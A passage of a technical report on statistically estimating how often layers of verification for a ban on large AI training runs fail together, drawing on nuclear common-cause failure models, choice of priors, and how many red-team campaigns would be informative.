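If they can settle this for all three joint evasions, the estimate of c no longer depends on qA and qB. With a uniform prior and s shared causes in 20 campaigns, the posterior for c is Beta(1 + s, 21 − s).

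| Joint evasions with a shared cause | Mean of c | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 13% | 1% to 32% |
| None of the three | 5% | 0.1% to 16% |
| One | 9% | 1% to 24% |
| Two | 14% | 3% to 30% |
| All three | 18% | 5% to 36% |

The ranges remain wide because 20 campaigns are few, but the investigation can halve the upper limit or rule out values near zero.

It also allows a more defensible use of the alpha-factor model. Under the NRC's definitions, two unrelated failures count as two single failures. If only one of the three joint evasions had a shared cause, the analysts should therefore enter one double failure and 11 single ones (the original seven plus two for each of the two coincidental evasions). The posterior mean of alpha-2 is then 4.2%, less than half the value from the raw counts.

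Nuclear experience suggests that judgments of cause are unreliable. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examined the NRC's attempts to estimate separate alpha factors for different causes of failure. The database used for these estimates allows only one cause per event, and analysts usually enter the proximate cause, the condition most readily identified as leading to the failure. In an example they take from the NRC's guidelines, a pump fails because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak and reached the controls because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. An analyst could reasonably blame the humidity, the leak or the maintenance.

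The choice of how far back to trace the causes of a miss matters more in a test of dependence, because it can decide whether two misses count as having a shared cause. Imagine a red team that disguises its network traffic to get past the taps and smooths its power use to get past the sensors. Both tricks might have worked because the team had obtained a file showing what the verifier regards as normal activity. Investigators who looked only at the tricks would miss this shared cause and record a coincidence. But almost any two misses have something in common if they are traced back far enough, such as the skill of the team. The organizers therefore need to decide before the exercise how far back to look, and should record the whole chain of causes for each miss instead of a single code.

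Wishart and colleagues also found that analysts coded the same failures inconsistently. Analysts coded one common-cause event as a construction or installation error, but in the separate records of its two failures they coded both as an inadequate procedure. Failures with an unknown cause include only two common-cause events but 437.6 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues suggest that analysts may spend more time on common-cause events, or that the reports on those events contain more about causes. Red-team organizers could easily do the same by investigating joint evasions carefully and single misses hardly at all. They would then find many shared causes without learning how often the same weaknesses had defeated only one layer.

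Some shared causes may need a separate estimate. Extreme environmental stress, such as debris in a plant's water intake, caused 21 common-cause events and 63.6 independent failures from 2006 to 2020. Its alpha-2 is 0.219, about ten times the mean of the generic prior. Wishart and colleagues argue that these failures are not random and that analysts should model them as consequences of the event that brought the debris. A similar argument applies to an attack that spreads training over consumer devices, which could defeat every layer that monitors specialized chips. An average value of c would overstate the dependence for most attacks and greatly understate it for this kind.

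But dividing the data by cause leaves few events in each category. About a quarter of the NRC's cause-based estimates have an error factor (roughly, the 95th percentile divided by the median) above 20. Wishart and colleagues say such a parameter "could generally be considered undetermined". With three joint evasions, analysts can describe the causes but can't estimate a rate for each.

### Late and dismissed alarms

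The four outcomes cover only cases where a layer clearly detects a violation or misses it. Real results will include alarms that come after the prohibited training run has finished and alarms that an inspector dismisses as a sensor fault. Organizers can settle many of these cases in advance by defining a detection, for example as an alarm that reaches the verifier within 30 days and leads to an inquiry. They can score the rest as fractions, as the NRC does in its impact vectors.

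Suppose A missed an attack and B raised an alarm that the inspector dismissed. If the analysts judge that a real inspector would have dismissed the alarm with a probability of 0.7, they count the campaign as 0.7 of a joint evasion and 0.3 of a miss by A alone.

If both results are ambiguous, separate scores for each layer are not enough to score a joint evasion. If analysts give A a 0.5 probability of a miss and B a 0.4 probability, multiplying them gives 0.2 of a joint evasion, but this assumes that the layers are independent, which is what the exercise is supposed to test. If the same tired inspector dismissed both alarms, a more alert one might have accepted both, and the count for a joint evasion could be as high as 0.4.

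| Outcome | Judged independently | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only A misses | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only B misses | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither misses | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Analysts should therefore score the four outcomes of the campaign together and make sure that the scores add up to 1.

With so few events, one such judgment can change the result substantially. Suppose that in one of the three joint evasions, B raised an alarm, but late. Counting this as a miss gives the original estimate of 9% for c. Counting it as half a miss leaves 2.5 joint evasions and 4.5 misses by A alone, which lowers the estimate to 5.8%. Counting it as a detection lowers the estimate to 2.5%. Analysts should report all three results, since reporting only the one from the fractional count would not show how much the estimate depends on this decision.

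When an alarm is dismissed, it can also be unclear which layer is responsible. If the sensors worked and the inspectors ignored them, it may be clearer to record the alarm and the verifier's final decision separately. Popov (2013) makes the same distinction in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*. When the states of the components do not fully determine whether the system fails, the system's result becomes an additional variable. This doubles the number of possible outcomes, from four to eight for two layers.

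### Layers that are not alike

The alpha-factor model was designed for groups of near-identical components, which the NRC describes as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Network taps and interviews with personnel share almost none of these features.

The difference matters even with two layers. If A had made all seven single misses in the 20 campaigns, B would have missed only the three violations that A also missed. The expected number of coincidences would then be 7 × 0/10, or zero, and the estimate of c would rise from 9% to 15%. The alpha-factor estimates would not change, because there would still be seven single failures and three double failures.

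Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, note that nearly all common-cause models rely on this kind of symmetry. The beta-factor model, one of the oldest, divides a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ, which corresponds to c. In the example, c is 9%, which is 26% of A's misses but 30% of B's, so no single β fits both layers. Applying A's β of 0.26 to B would give a shared part of 7.7% instead of 9%, even though the same cause acts on both.

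With three layers, a symmetric model can also attribute dependence to the wrong pairs. Suppose red teams test network taps, power sensors and interviews together, and exactly two layers miss in six campaigns, always the taps and the sensors. A symmetric model would assign two of these double misses to each of the three possible pairs. If the inspected state later refused interviews, the verifier would have to rely on the taps and sensors alone, and the model would have assigned that pair only two of its six double misses.

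Shorthill and colleagues discuss a case in which three components share procedures and two of them also share a location. If those two are also put in a group of their own, the alpha-factor model can produce two different probabilities for the same joint failure, and an analyst may count it twice. They adopt a modified beta-factor model, in which each group has its own β and a shared cause always defeats every member of the group. This model avoids the double counting but still requires components with equal failure probabilities. Most models that drop this requirement need data that are not available for new software, and certainly not for verification layers.

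### More than two layers

Each additional layer doubles the number of possible outcomes, so m layers have 2^m. Since the outcomes' probabilities must add up to 1, there are 2^m − 1 unknowns. Popov works through a system with four components, which has 16 outcomes and 15 unknowns. The six layers that Baker and colleagues proposed would have 64 outcomes and 63 unknowns. After 20 campaigns, at least 44 of those outcomes would never have occurred, so the results would be almost useless without further assumptions.

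Popov considers several ways to simplify the problem. One is to assume that one of his four components is perfect, which reduces the number of unknowns from 15 to seven. Another is to study part of the system in detail and use the result to correct a simpler model that treats this part as a single component. In his invented examples, the corrected predictions were often, but not always, more accurate than those of the simpler model.

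Analysts can also extend the shared-cause model to all six layers. With one cause that defeats every layer, the model has seven unknowns: c and a separate miss rate for each layer. Analysts can add causes for groups of layers that they have reason to connect. For example, one cause might defeat the three technical layers (chip features, taps and sensors) and another the two that rely on personnel (whistleblowers and interviews), while national intelligence belongs to neither group. Adding these two causes brings the total to nine unknowns instead of 63.

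To see what the group causes do, suppose that each layer otherwise misses 30% of attacks and that each group's shared cause occurs in 10% of campaigns, independently of the other's. The technical layers all miss with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³, or 12.4%, and the personnel layers with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3², or 18.1%. Including national intelligence, the probability that all six miss is

0.124 × 0.181 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0067.

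This probability is nine times the 0.0007 expected if all six layers were independent. A cause that defeated all six in only 1% of campaigns would add more to it than everything else combined.

The choice of which causes to include therefore matters, and later data may not correct it. Popov distinguishes two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that learning about one component's failure rate tells analysts nothing about another's. If this is wrong, the results of joint tests can still reveal that the components fail together. The second is that the failures themselves are independent, and once analysts assume this, even very strong evidence to the contrary cannot change the estimate. An analyst who leaves out the cause that defeats all six layers has set its probability to zero, and Bayes' rule will keep it there however many joint evasions the red teams achieve.

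## What prior should be used when there is no failure record?

If there is no record of verification layers failing together, analysts have to base their prior on something else. When red teams produce only 10 or 20 events, the choice of prior can change the estimate of dependence severalfold.

### Borrowing from nuclear plants

The NRC's generic prior for groups of two, Beta(0.469, 22.41), is the obvious candidate. It is based on a long record and is easy to update. It also suits an agreement between rivals because neither side helped create it. If one state's experts supplied the prior, the other state might suspect them of choosing it to make the layers look better or worse than they are.

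There is some precedent for borrowing priors from the NRC's database, which publishes them under the label "No Data (Prior Only)" for cases where no reasonable set of failure data exists. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes how British analysts considered using them for advanced gas-cooled reactors. Britain has few of these reactors, and they contain many components that the NRC's database does not cover. Preliminary estimates from British records put the alpha factors for failures of three or more components at zero, which would be unwise to rely on.

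The NRC's data are much less relevant to verification layers than to a gas-cooled reactor, because they mostly describe accidental failures of similar machines. Layers as different as network taps and interviews might fail together less often than two identical pumps, but a red team looks for any weaknesses they share. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, so there is no reason to expect the nuclear mean of 2% to be even roughly right.

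Analysts who take their prior from nuclear plant data also have to choose which equipment to use, because the share of joint failures is twelve times as high for strainers as for generators. Strainers may be the better model for layers under attack, because the same debris reaches all of them at once, but this is only an analogy.

The generic prior is now well documented, but Ma and colleagues found that nobody had published the method behind earlier versions, and they relied on a 2010 white paper to reconstruct it. They also found that several of the NRC's updates between 2007 and 2015 printed a new prior, with a mean of 0.026 for alpha-2, while the software kept using the 2005 version, with a mean of 0.041.

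British engineers have another method, the Unified Partial Method, which needs no failure records. It scores a system in eight categories, including separation, safety culture and operator interaction, and converts the scores into a beta factor. A similar score sheet for verification could ask whether two layers share software, staff or suppliers, but it would be hard to decide how much weight to give each answer. The weights in the British method came from an analysis of electrical systems and from discussions with engineers. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a study in which the method gave significantly higher common-cause probabilities than plant data did. There would be no data to check a score sheet for verification layers against until red teams had produced some.

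### Portable equipment and the factor of 4

The NRC has already evaluated a set of borrowed priors. US nuclear plants keep portable pumps, generators and compressors, known as FLEX equipment, for emergencies more severe than the plants were designed to withstand. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body, collected data on 589 pieces of this equipment and estimated 32 failure probabilities and rates. The NRC counted 11 estimates with too little data to be used on their own, meaning fewer than 50 attempted starts or fewer than 100 hours of running.

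For these 11, the group took the record of similar equipment permanently installed in the plants and multiplied both the mean and the standard deviation by 4. It raised the mean because portable equipment might be less reliable or harder to use, and it widened the distribution because the installed equipment's record might not apply. One type of diesel pump had no data of its own, so its estimated probability of failing to start was four times the installed figure of 0.217%, or 0.87%.

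Idaho National Laboratory reviewed this work for the NRC in *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data* (Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020). The reviewers found no attempt to validate the factor of 4 and judged the priors "deficient for use in risk assessments". They suggested testing the factor on types of portable equipment with plenty of data, and their report contains the figures needed to do this. The table shows the three types with the most attempted starts, and the turbine generators that the reviewers used as their example.

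| Portable equipment | Failures to start | Failure rate | Rate for installed equipment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators, medium voltage | 67 of 2,346 | 2.9% | 0.29% | 9.9 |
| Diesel pumps, low pressure | 40 of 1,666 | 2.4% | 0.22% | 11.1 |
| Diesel pumps, medium pressure | 24 of 1,659 | 1.4% | 0.22% | 6.7 |
| Turbine generators, medium voltage | 6 of 158 | 3.8% | 5.1% | 0.7 |

The factor of 4 is too low for three of these types and too high for the fourth. Some of the records are old and may be unreliable, but a single multiplier clearly works badly even between installed and portable versions of the same machine. Nobody could run this check for verification layers, because no type of layer has plenty of data.

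The reviewers also objected to how the group set the width of its priors. If the posterior seemed too narrow after an update, the group widened the prior and ran the update again. Gentillon and colleagues replied that "a prior distribution must be prior". Analysts who dislike a posterior can collect more data, but they should not change the prior. If they do, the posterior can never become narrow, however much data they collect.

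For the same reason, analysts must not use the same campaigns both to build a prior and to update it. Suppose three of ten events are joint evasions, and analysts use them to build a Beta(3, 7) prior. Updating it with the same ten events gives Beta(6, 14). The mean is still 30%, but the standard deviation falls from 14 to 10 percentage points, as if the red teams had produced 20 events. Analysts could instead use campaigns against one pair of layers to build a prior for a different pair. The reviewers approved of this kind of borrowing, in which the multiplier for equipment with few records comes from well-documented equipment.

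NRC staff shared the concern about relying on engineering judgment in the agency's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020). They asked whether other portable equipment would be a better starting point than installed equipment, and noted that the PWR Owners Group had not analyzed common-cause failures. The FLEX case is therefore a precedent for borrowing the failure rates of single components, but not an estimate of dependence. These criticisms apply to the group's 2020 draft, which it later revised as *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (2022).

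### Why a lighter prior can be less cautious

Analysts who think the NRC prior is too narrow might keep its mean but give it less weight. The table gives the posterior mean of alpha-2 after 20 events under the NRC prior, this lower-weight version and a uniform prior, for different numbers of joint evasions with a shared cause among those events.

| Prior | Weight | No shared-cause evasions | One | Five |
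|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC generic, Beta(0.469, 22.41) | 23 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 12.8% |
| Same mean but lighter, Beta(0.041, 1.959) | 2 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 22.9% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |

When five of the 20 events are shared-cause evasions, the lighter prior gives an estimate of 22.9%, close to the observed 25%, whereas the NRC prior gives 12.8%. When none are, the lighter prior gives 0.2%, about a sixth of the NRC prior's estimate, so analysts who chose it out of caution would conclude from only 20 events that the layers almost never fail together.

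A light prior lets the estimate move quickly toward the data, which here are all zeros. The shape of the distribution makes this worse. A beta distribution with a weight of 2 can have a mean of 2% only if it puts most of its probability very close to zero and a little on very large values. The lighter prior gives a 78% probability that alpha-2 is below 0.1%, compared with 19% for the NRC prior. After 20 events without a shared-cause evasion, the large values are very unlikely and the posterior median is about one in a billion. The posterior's 95th percentile is 0.9%, compared with 4.3% under the NRC prior and 13% under the uniform prior.

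The parameter a is in effect the number of joint evasions assumed before testing, and it determines how much a single red-team success matters. Observing one joint evasion instead of none multiplies the posterior mean by (a + 1)/a, which is 2 for the uniform prior, 3 for the NRC prior and 25 for the lighter one. With the lighter prior, a single lucky success could therefore completely change the verifier's assessment of the system.

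The NRC's constrained noninformative prior, a diffuse distribution with a fixed mean, avoids this by keeping a at about 0.5. Gentillon and colleagues considered it an acceptable replacement for the owners' group's method, with its mean set to some multiple of the installed record. For verification, this would mean raising the NRC's mean of 2.05% and recalculating the prior. Multiplying the mean by 4 gives Beta(0.5, 5.6), and by 10 gives Beta(0.5, 1.9).

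| Mean of the prior | No shared-cause evasions in 20 events | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% (NRC × 4) | 1.9% | 5.7% | 21.1% |
| 20.5% (NRC × 10) | 2.2% | 6.7% | 24.5% |

The choice of multiplier hardly matters here, because a prior of this type carries less weight as its mean rises. This helps when nobody can justify either number.

The uniform prior gives the highest estimates in all three cases, but using it means believing that half of all events are likely to be shared-cause evasions. It also becomes harder to apply with more layers. Rowlands and El-Shanawany put a separate uniform prior on each of four alpha factors and updated them with 14 invented failures. The four posterior means, which should add up to 1, added up to 1.12.

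### Upper and lower estimates

In *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) call the effect of the prior "somewhat alarming". In their example, a group of four components has had 36 failure events, 35 involving one component and one involving two. The estimated share of events in which all four fail is 0.1% with a diffuse prior of weight 10 and 2.5% with a uniform prior. The data cannot establish which estimate is right, because no such event has occurred.

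Their solution is to use a whole set of priors. They adapt the imprecise Dirichlet model of the statistician Peter Walley, in which analysts give a range for the prior mean, t, and a range for the prior weight, s. They call s the learning parameter, because it controls how fast the estimate moves toward the data. If n₂ of N events are shared-cause evasions, each pair of values gives a posterior mean of

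(n₂ + st)/(N + s).

The smallest and largest results are the lower and upper estimates. They always occur at the ends of the ranges, so the calculation is short.

Walley's model typically uses a fixed s of 2. Troffaes and colleagues reject this value because the estimates fall too fast when a type of failure has not yet occurred. In their example, 36 events were enough to reduce the estimate for a fourfold failure from 0.5% to less than 0.03%. They recommend a range for s instead, typically from 1 to 10, and suggest two questions for choosing it:

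- How many single failures in a row would make you halve your upper estimate for joint failures? The answer is the upper limit of s.
- How many joint failures in a row would make you halve your lower estimate for single failures? The answer is the lower limit.

An expert on chip security could answer these questions without knowing what a beta distribution is. An expert who answers ten and one needs ten events to believe good news but only one to believe bad news.

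Suppose analysts of two verification layers put t between 2% and 20% and s between 1 and 10. After 20 events, their estimates would be as follows.

| Shared-cause evasions | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 34.0% | 48.6% |

The range is widest in the last row, where the observed share of 50% is far above what the analysts expected. If they had fixed s at 10, the upper estimate would have been only 40%. Allowing smaller values of s widens the range when the prior and the data conflict, so the reader can see that something is wrong.

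These ranges cover only the posterior mean. They don't include the uncertainty from having so few events, and Troffaes and colleagues leave the calculation of full intervals to future work. The ranges for t and s also still depend on judgment. A range of 0.1% to 6.7% reflects 20 events without a shared-cause evasion more fairly than the 1.1% from the NRC prior alone, though a verifier may find it unhelpful.

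### The least favorable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference requires analysts to specify even less. They state only the beliefs they can defend, then look for the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, developed a version of this after talking to engineers involved in licensing a protection system with two channels. The engineers assumed that one channel would fail on one demand in 10,000 and the other on one in 100, and multiplied these to get one in a million for the system. They knew that the failures might be dependent, but thought their figures for the channels were pessimistic enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that nobody had checked whether those figures were pessimistic enough to offset the error from assuming independence.

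Their alternative starts from a belief that dependence is "not worse than independence", meaning that the joint failure probability pAB is no higher than pA × pB. The assessor states a doubt, d, the probability that this belief is false. An assessor could reasonably be 90% sure that pAB is no higher than pA × pB, but it makes little sense to be 90% sure that the two are exactly equal, because exact independence is a single point on a spectrum.

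If pA and pB are known, the worst prior that fits this belief has only two possible values. With probability 1 − d the joint probability equals pA × pB, and with probability d it is as high as it can be, which is the smaller of pA and pB. The expected joint probability is therefore at most

(1 − d) × pA pB + d × min(pA, pB).

Suppose two verification layers each miss 10% of violations. If there is a 20% chance that they always miss the same violations, and otherwise they fail independently, the probability that both miss a violation is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 2.8%. This is a share of all campaigns as well as of events.

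If red teams then run 20 campaigns without a joint evasion, 10% is no longer the most damaging value, because a true rate of 10% would have only a 12% chance of producing that record. The worst prior now puts the doubt at 6.1%, which is high enough to raise the expected rate but low enough that 20 campaigns could plausibly produce no joint evasion. The upper bound on the expected rate falls to 1.4%, and the doubt falls from 20% to 8%.

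The result depends heavily on the doubt, d. With a doubt of 50%, the bound in this example would be 5.5% before the campaigns and 2.3% after them. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, supporting a claim of one failure in a million demands takes 43,667 tests without a failure if the doubt is 10%, but only 1,055 if it is 1%. They expect the hardest part of using the method to be arriving at a believable figure for the doubt. Their only evidence is Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, in which a statistical test found 23 of 162 pairs, or 14%, to be worse than independent. The test did not detect such dependence in the other 139 pairs, but that does not rule it out. There is no such experiment for verification layers, and given the shared weaknesses that Baker and colleagues describe, a doubt as low as 14% would be hard to defend.

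The worst prior is also conservative only for the mean. In the 20-campaign example, it assigns zero probability to joint evasion rates above 6.1%, so a verifier who used it to calculate a 95% upper limit would get too low a figure.

A more serious problem arises when tests do produce failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, presented a method for systems in which one channel, B, is so simple that it may have no faults. To be conservative, the method assumes that if B is not perfect, it fails every time the other channel, A, fails. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, showed that this assumption stays conservative as long as neither channel fails in testing. But if A fails in a test and B works, Bayes' rule implies that B is perfect and the system can never fail, because under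 the assumption an imperfect B would have failed too.

The same thing could happen with verification. To be cautious, analysts might assume that inspectors either catch every violation or miss everything that the network taps miss. The first time inspectors caught a red team that had got past the taps, the analysts would have to conclude that inspectors catch everything. Conservative priors are safest when the record contains no failures, which will rarely be the case after a good red team has tested the system.

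### When the prior and the results disagree

With five shared-cause evasions in 20 events, the NRC prior gives an estimate of 12.8%, about halfway between its mean of 2% and the observed 25%. This estimate is not a reasonable compromise, because if the NRC prior described these layers, the chance of seeing five or more such evasions would be about one in 200. It is much more likely that the layers do not behave like pumps and valves. Gentillon and colleagues warn that Bayesian updating requires the prior and the data to be compatible, and that otherwise the posterior stays close to the prior despite the data.

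The analysts would then be tempted to switch to a lighter prior, which would mean choosing a prior because of the results, as the owners' group did with its portable pumps. They can avoid this by writing down the alternative prior before the campaigns begin. For example, they could give a 50% probability to the NRC prior and 50% to the uniform one. Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward whichever prior predicted the results better.

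| Shared-cause evasions in 20 events | Probability of the NRC prior after the update | Posterior mean of alpha-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 78% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 6% | 26.4% |

After five evasions, the analysts give the NRC prior almost no weight, which the rules allow. After no evasions, they rely on it almost entirely, because it predicts a clean record. Being more skeptical of it at the start changes this less than one might expect. If they had initially given the NRC prior only a 10% probability, 20 events without a shared-cause evasion would have raised that to 63%, and the estimate would be 2.4%.

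## How many campaigns would be informative?

With only 10 or 20 events, the choice of prior can still determine the result. How many campaigns are worth paying for depends on what the verifier wants to find out. Twenty can be enough to help decide whether to add another layer, but showing that two layers almost never fail together can take several hundred.

The first calculations below assume that campaigns are independent. Real campaigns will rarely be independent, and accounting for this raises the number needed.

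### Setting an upper limit on joint evasion

If red teams evade both layers with probability q in each campaign, the probability of no joint evasions in n independent campaigns is (1 − q)^n. Analysts can rule out a value of q if it would have made such a clean record very unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5%. The number of clean campaigns needed is

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), rounded up.

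To support an upper limit of 10%, the red teams need 29 campaigns without a joint evasion. A limit of 5% takes 59, and a limit of 1% takes 299. For a limit of q, the number is approximately 3/q. If any joint evasions occur, the red teams need more campaigns to support the same limit.

| Upper limit, with 95% confidence | No joint evasions | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
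| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The 29 campaigns are less useful if separate tests have already shown that each layer misses 10% of violations, because the joint evasion rate then cannot exceed 10%. Showing that the rate is no higher than the 1% expected of independent layers takes 299 campaigns without a joint evasion. But if the true rate is 1%, the chance of that result is only 5%. The true rate would have to be about 0.07% for the chance to be 80%.

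This method cannot confirm the very low probabilities that people calculate for many layers. A verifier would need about three million clean campaigns to show the one-in-a-million rate calculated earlier for six independent layers.

A favorable prior reduces the number of tests needed, sometimes drastically. In *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone apply the formula to two programs that record a phone's position to help a person with dementia find the way home. To be 99% confident that both programs fail together less than about once in 10,000 uses, they need 46,557 tests without a joint failure. The number rises to 51,793 when they restrict the joint failure rate to the range allowed by the programs' individual failure rates and treat every value in that range as equally likely. It falls to 951 with a prior concentrated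 on low values, because that prior already puts nearly all of its probability below the target rate.

### Detecting dependence

A verifier may instead want to know whether the layers are dependent at all. This requires comparing how often B misses the attacks that A misses with how often it misses the others. The strength of the relationship is the correlation between the two layers' misses,

φ = (pAB − pA pB)/√(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)),

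which is zero if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same attacks.

The number of campaigns also depends on how often the verifier is willing to be wrong. A common standard is a 5% chance of reporting dependence when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting it when it exists. The 80% is called the power of the test. With this standard,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²/φ² ≈ 7.85/φ².

Suppose each layer misses 30% of attacks and B misses half of the attacks A misses. Then pAB is 15% instead of the 9% expected under independence, φ is 0.29, and the verifier needs about 96 campaigns. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and B misses 30% of the attacks A misses, φ is 0.22 and the verifier needs about 160 campaigns.

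These figures are approximate. The formula assumes that results vary as much from one exercise to the next as they would if the layers were independent, but dependence increases the variation. The last column of the table allows for this.

| Miss rate of each layer | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Campaigns, simple formula | Campaigns, allowing for extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 96 | 98 |
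| 10% | 30% | 159 | 208 |
| 10% | 53% (shared cause in 5% of attacks) | 35 | 49 |
| 10% | 18% (shared cause in 1% of attacks) | 950 | 1,100 |

Even the last column is unreliable when the counts are small. In the second row, 160 campaigns against independent layers would produce only 1.6 joint evasions on average, and both formulas assume larger counts. Testing only for positive dependence, the kind that worries a verifier, reduces the simple figures for the first two rows to about 76 and 125.

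The 20 campaigns in the earlier example, with three joint evasions, fall far short of this. If the true rates exactly matched their results, φ would be 0.21 and the verifier would need about 185 campaigns. Twenty campaigns would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the dependence, so finding no significant dependence after 20 is almost no evidence of independence.

A rare shared cause is very hard to detect with two layers, because both often fail together by chance, but it is easier to detect with six. If each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, all six fail together one time in a million. A shared cause that defeats all six in 1% of campaigns raises that rate to about 1%. Joint evasion by chance is so unlikely that a single case would be enough to reject independence, and 161 campaigns have an 80% chance of producing at least one.

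### Improving on the prior

A Bayesian analyst can measure progress by how much the campaigns are likely to narrow the distribution for θ, the share of events that are joint evasions with a shared cause. The usual measure of a distribution's width is its variance, the square of the standard deviation. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the average posterior variance after n events is

prior variance × (a + b)/(a + b + n).

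This follows from the general rule that the prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean. The more the results are likely to move the estimate, the less uncertainty they leave on average.

The formula implies that halving the variance requires a number of events equal to the prior weight. For the NRC's two-component prior, Beta(0.469, 22.41), this is about 23 events. If each layer independently misses 20% of attacks, 36% of attacks (1 − 0.8²) get past at least one layer, so the red teams need about 64 campaigns to produce 23 events. They would need about 45 campaigns if each layer missed 30%, and about 121 if each missed 10%.

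Groups with more layers produce events more often, but the NRC's priors for them are also heavier.

| Layers | Events needed to halve the variance | Campaigns, if each layer independently misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 64 |
| 3 | 59 | 121 |
| 4 | 93 | 158 |
| 6 | 229 | 310 |

Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%. Halving the standard deviation takes about 69 events for two layers, which is three times the prior weight.

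The reduction in variance is also only an average over very different outcomes. Under the two-component prior, there is a 72% chance that none of the 23 events is a shared-cause evasion, in which case the variance would fall by about three quarters. There is a 17% chance that exactly one is, and the variance would then fall by only a fifth. With two or more, the analysts would end up less certain than when they started, because the results would contradict the prior.

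The mean also rises more easily than it falls. A shared-cause evasion in the first event would triple it, from 2.05% to 6.2%, but halving it would take about 23 events without one. A short exercise can therefore show that the layers are worse than the analysts thought, but can provide little evidence that they are better.

An estimate can still be imprecise after a large reduction in variance. A uniform prior has a weight of only 2, so two events are enough to halve its variance, but the analysts would still know very little about θ. To estimate a θ of around 30% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, they would need about 81 events, whichever weak prior they start from.

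These numbers apply to a single θ, so analysts who want a separate estimate for each type of attack need enough events of each type. Ma and colleagues quote a white paper that recommends grouping similar categories when events are scarce.

### Changing a decision

Campaigns that fall far short of these numbers can still be worth running, as long as the results could change what the verifier does. The expected benefit, which decision theorists call the value of information, is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the results.

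Suppose a verifier has two layers and is considering a third. A missed violation would do $1 billion of damage, and the verifier expects one attempt. The third layer would cost $30 million and catch 90% of the violations that the other two miss. The verifier thinks the existing layers together probably miss 2% of violations, but sees a 10% chance that a shared weakness raises this to 10%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including the damage.

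| Choice | If joint evasion is 2% | If joint evasion is 10% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two layers | $20 million | $100 million | $28 million |
| Add the third | $32 million | $40 million | $32.8 million |

Without more information, the verifier should keep two layers. If it knew the true rate, it would add the third layer only when the layers shared a weakness, and its expected cost would fall to $22 million. Perfect information would therefore be worth $6 million, which is the most any series of campaigns could be worth.

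Suppose red teams run 20 campaigns. The verifier should add the layer if the probability of a shared weakness rises above 17%, where adding it and not adding it have the same expected cost. One joint evasion leaves the probability at 10%, because that result is about equally likely (27%) whether or not there is a shared weakness. Two joint evasions raise it to 37%, which is enough to justify adding the layer. The red teams have a 61% chance of achieving two or more if there is a shared weakness and a 6% chance if there is not. With these probabilities, running the campaigns lowers the expected cost from $28 million to $25 million, so they are worth $3 million.

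| Campaigns | Joint evasions needed to justify the third layer | Value of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $1.9 million |
| 20 | 2 | $3.0 million |
| 50 | 3 | $4.5 million |
| 100 | 6 | $5.5 million |

If each campaign costs $100,000, the verifier gains by running 20 for $2 million but loses by running 50 for $5 million. However, 20 campaigns are too few to support an upper limit of 10% on the probability of joint evasion, even if none of them achieves it.

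If the third layer cost more than $90 million, it would not be worth adding even if there were a shared weakness. The campaigns would then have no value for this decision, because no result could change it.

The figures in this example are invented, and a real verifier would find it very hard to estimate the damage from a missed violation. It could still write down in advance which results would lead it to add a layer, repair a component the layers share, or do nothing. If it would do the same thing after every plausible result, it should spend the campaign money on something else.

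### When campaigns resemble each other

Campaigns by the same red team tend to have similar results because the team uses the same skills and tools. The within-team correlation, ρ, measures this similarity on a scale from 0, where a team's results are no more alike than results from different teams, to 1, where a team always gets the same result. If 10% of campaigns achieve joint evasion and ρ is 0.5, a team that has succeeded once has a 55% chance of succeeding in another campaign.

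If each team runs m campaigns, n campaigns in total give about as much information on the average success rate as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. Forty campaigns by four teams, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 40/5.5, or about seven independent campaigns. More teams make the same 40 campaigns worth much more.

| Teams | Campaigns per team | Effective number of campaigns |
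|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 20 | 2 | 27 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 |

Running more campaigns with the same four teams hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would provide no more information than eight independent campaigns (4/0.5).

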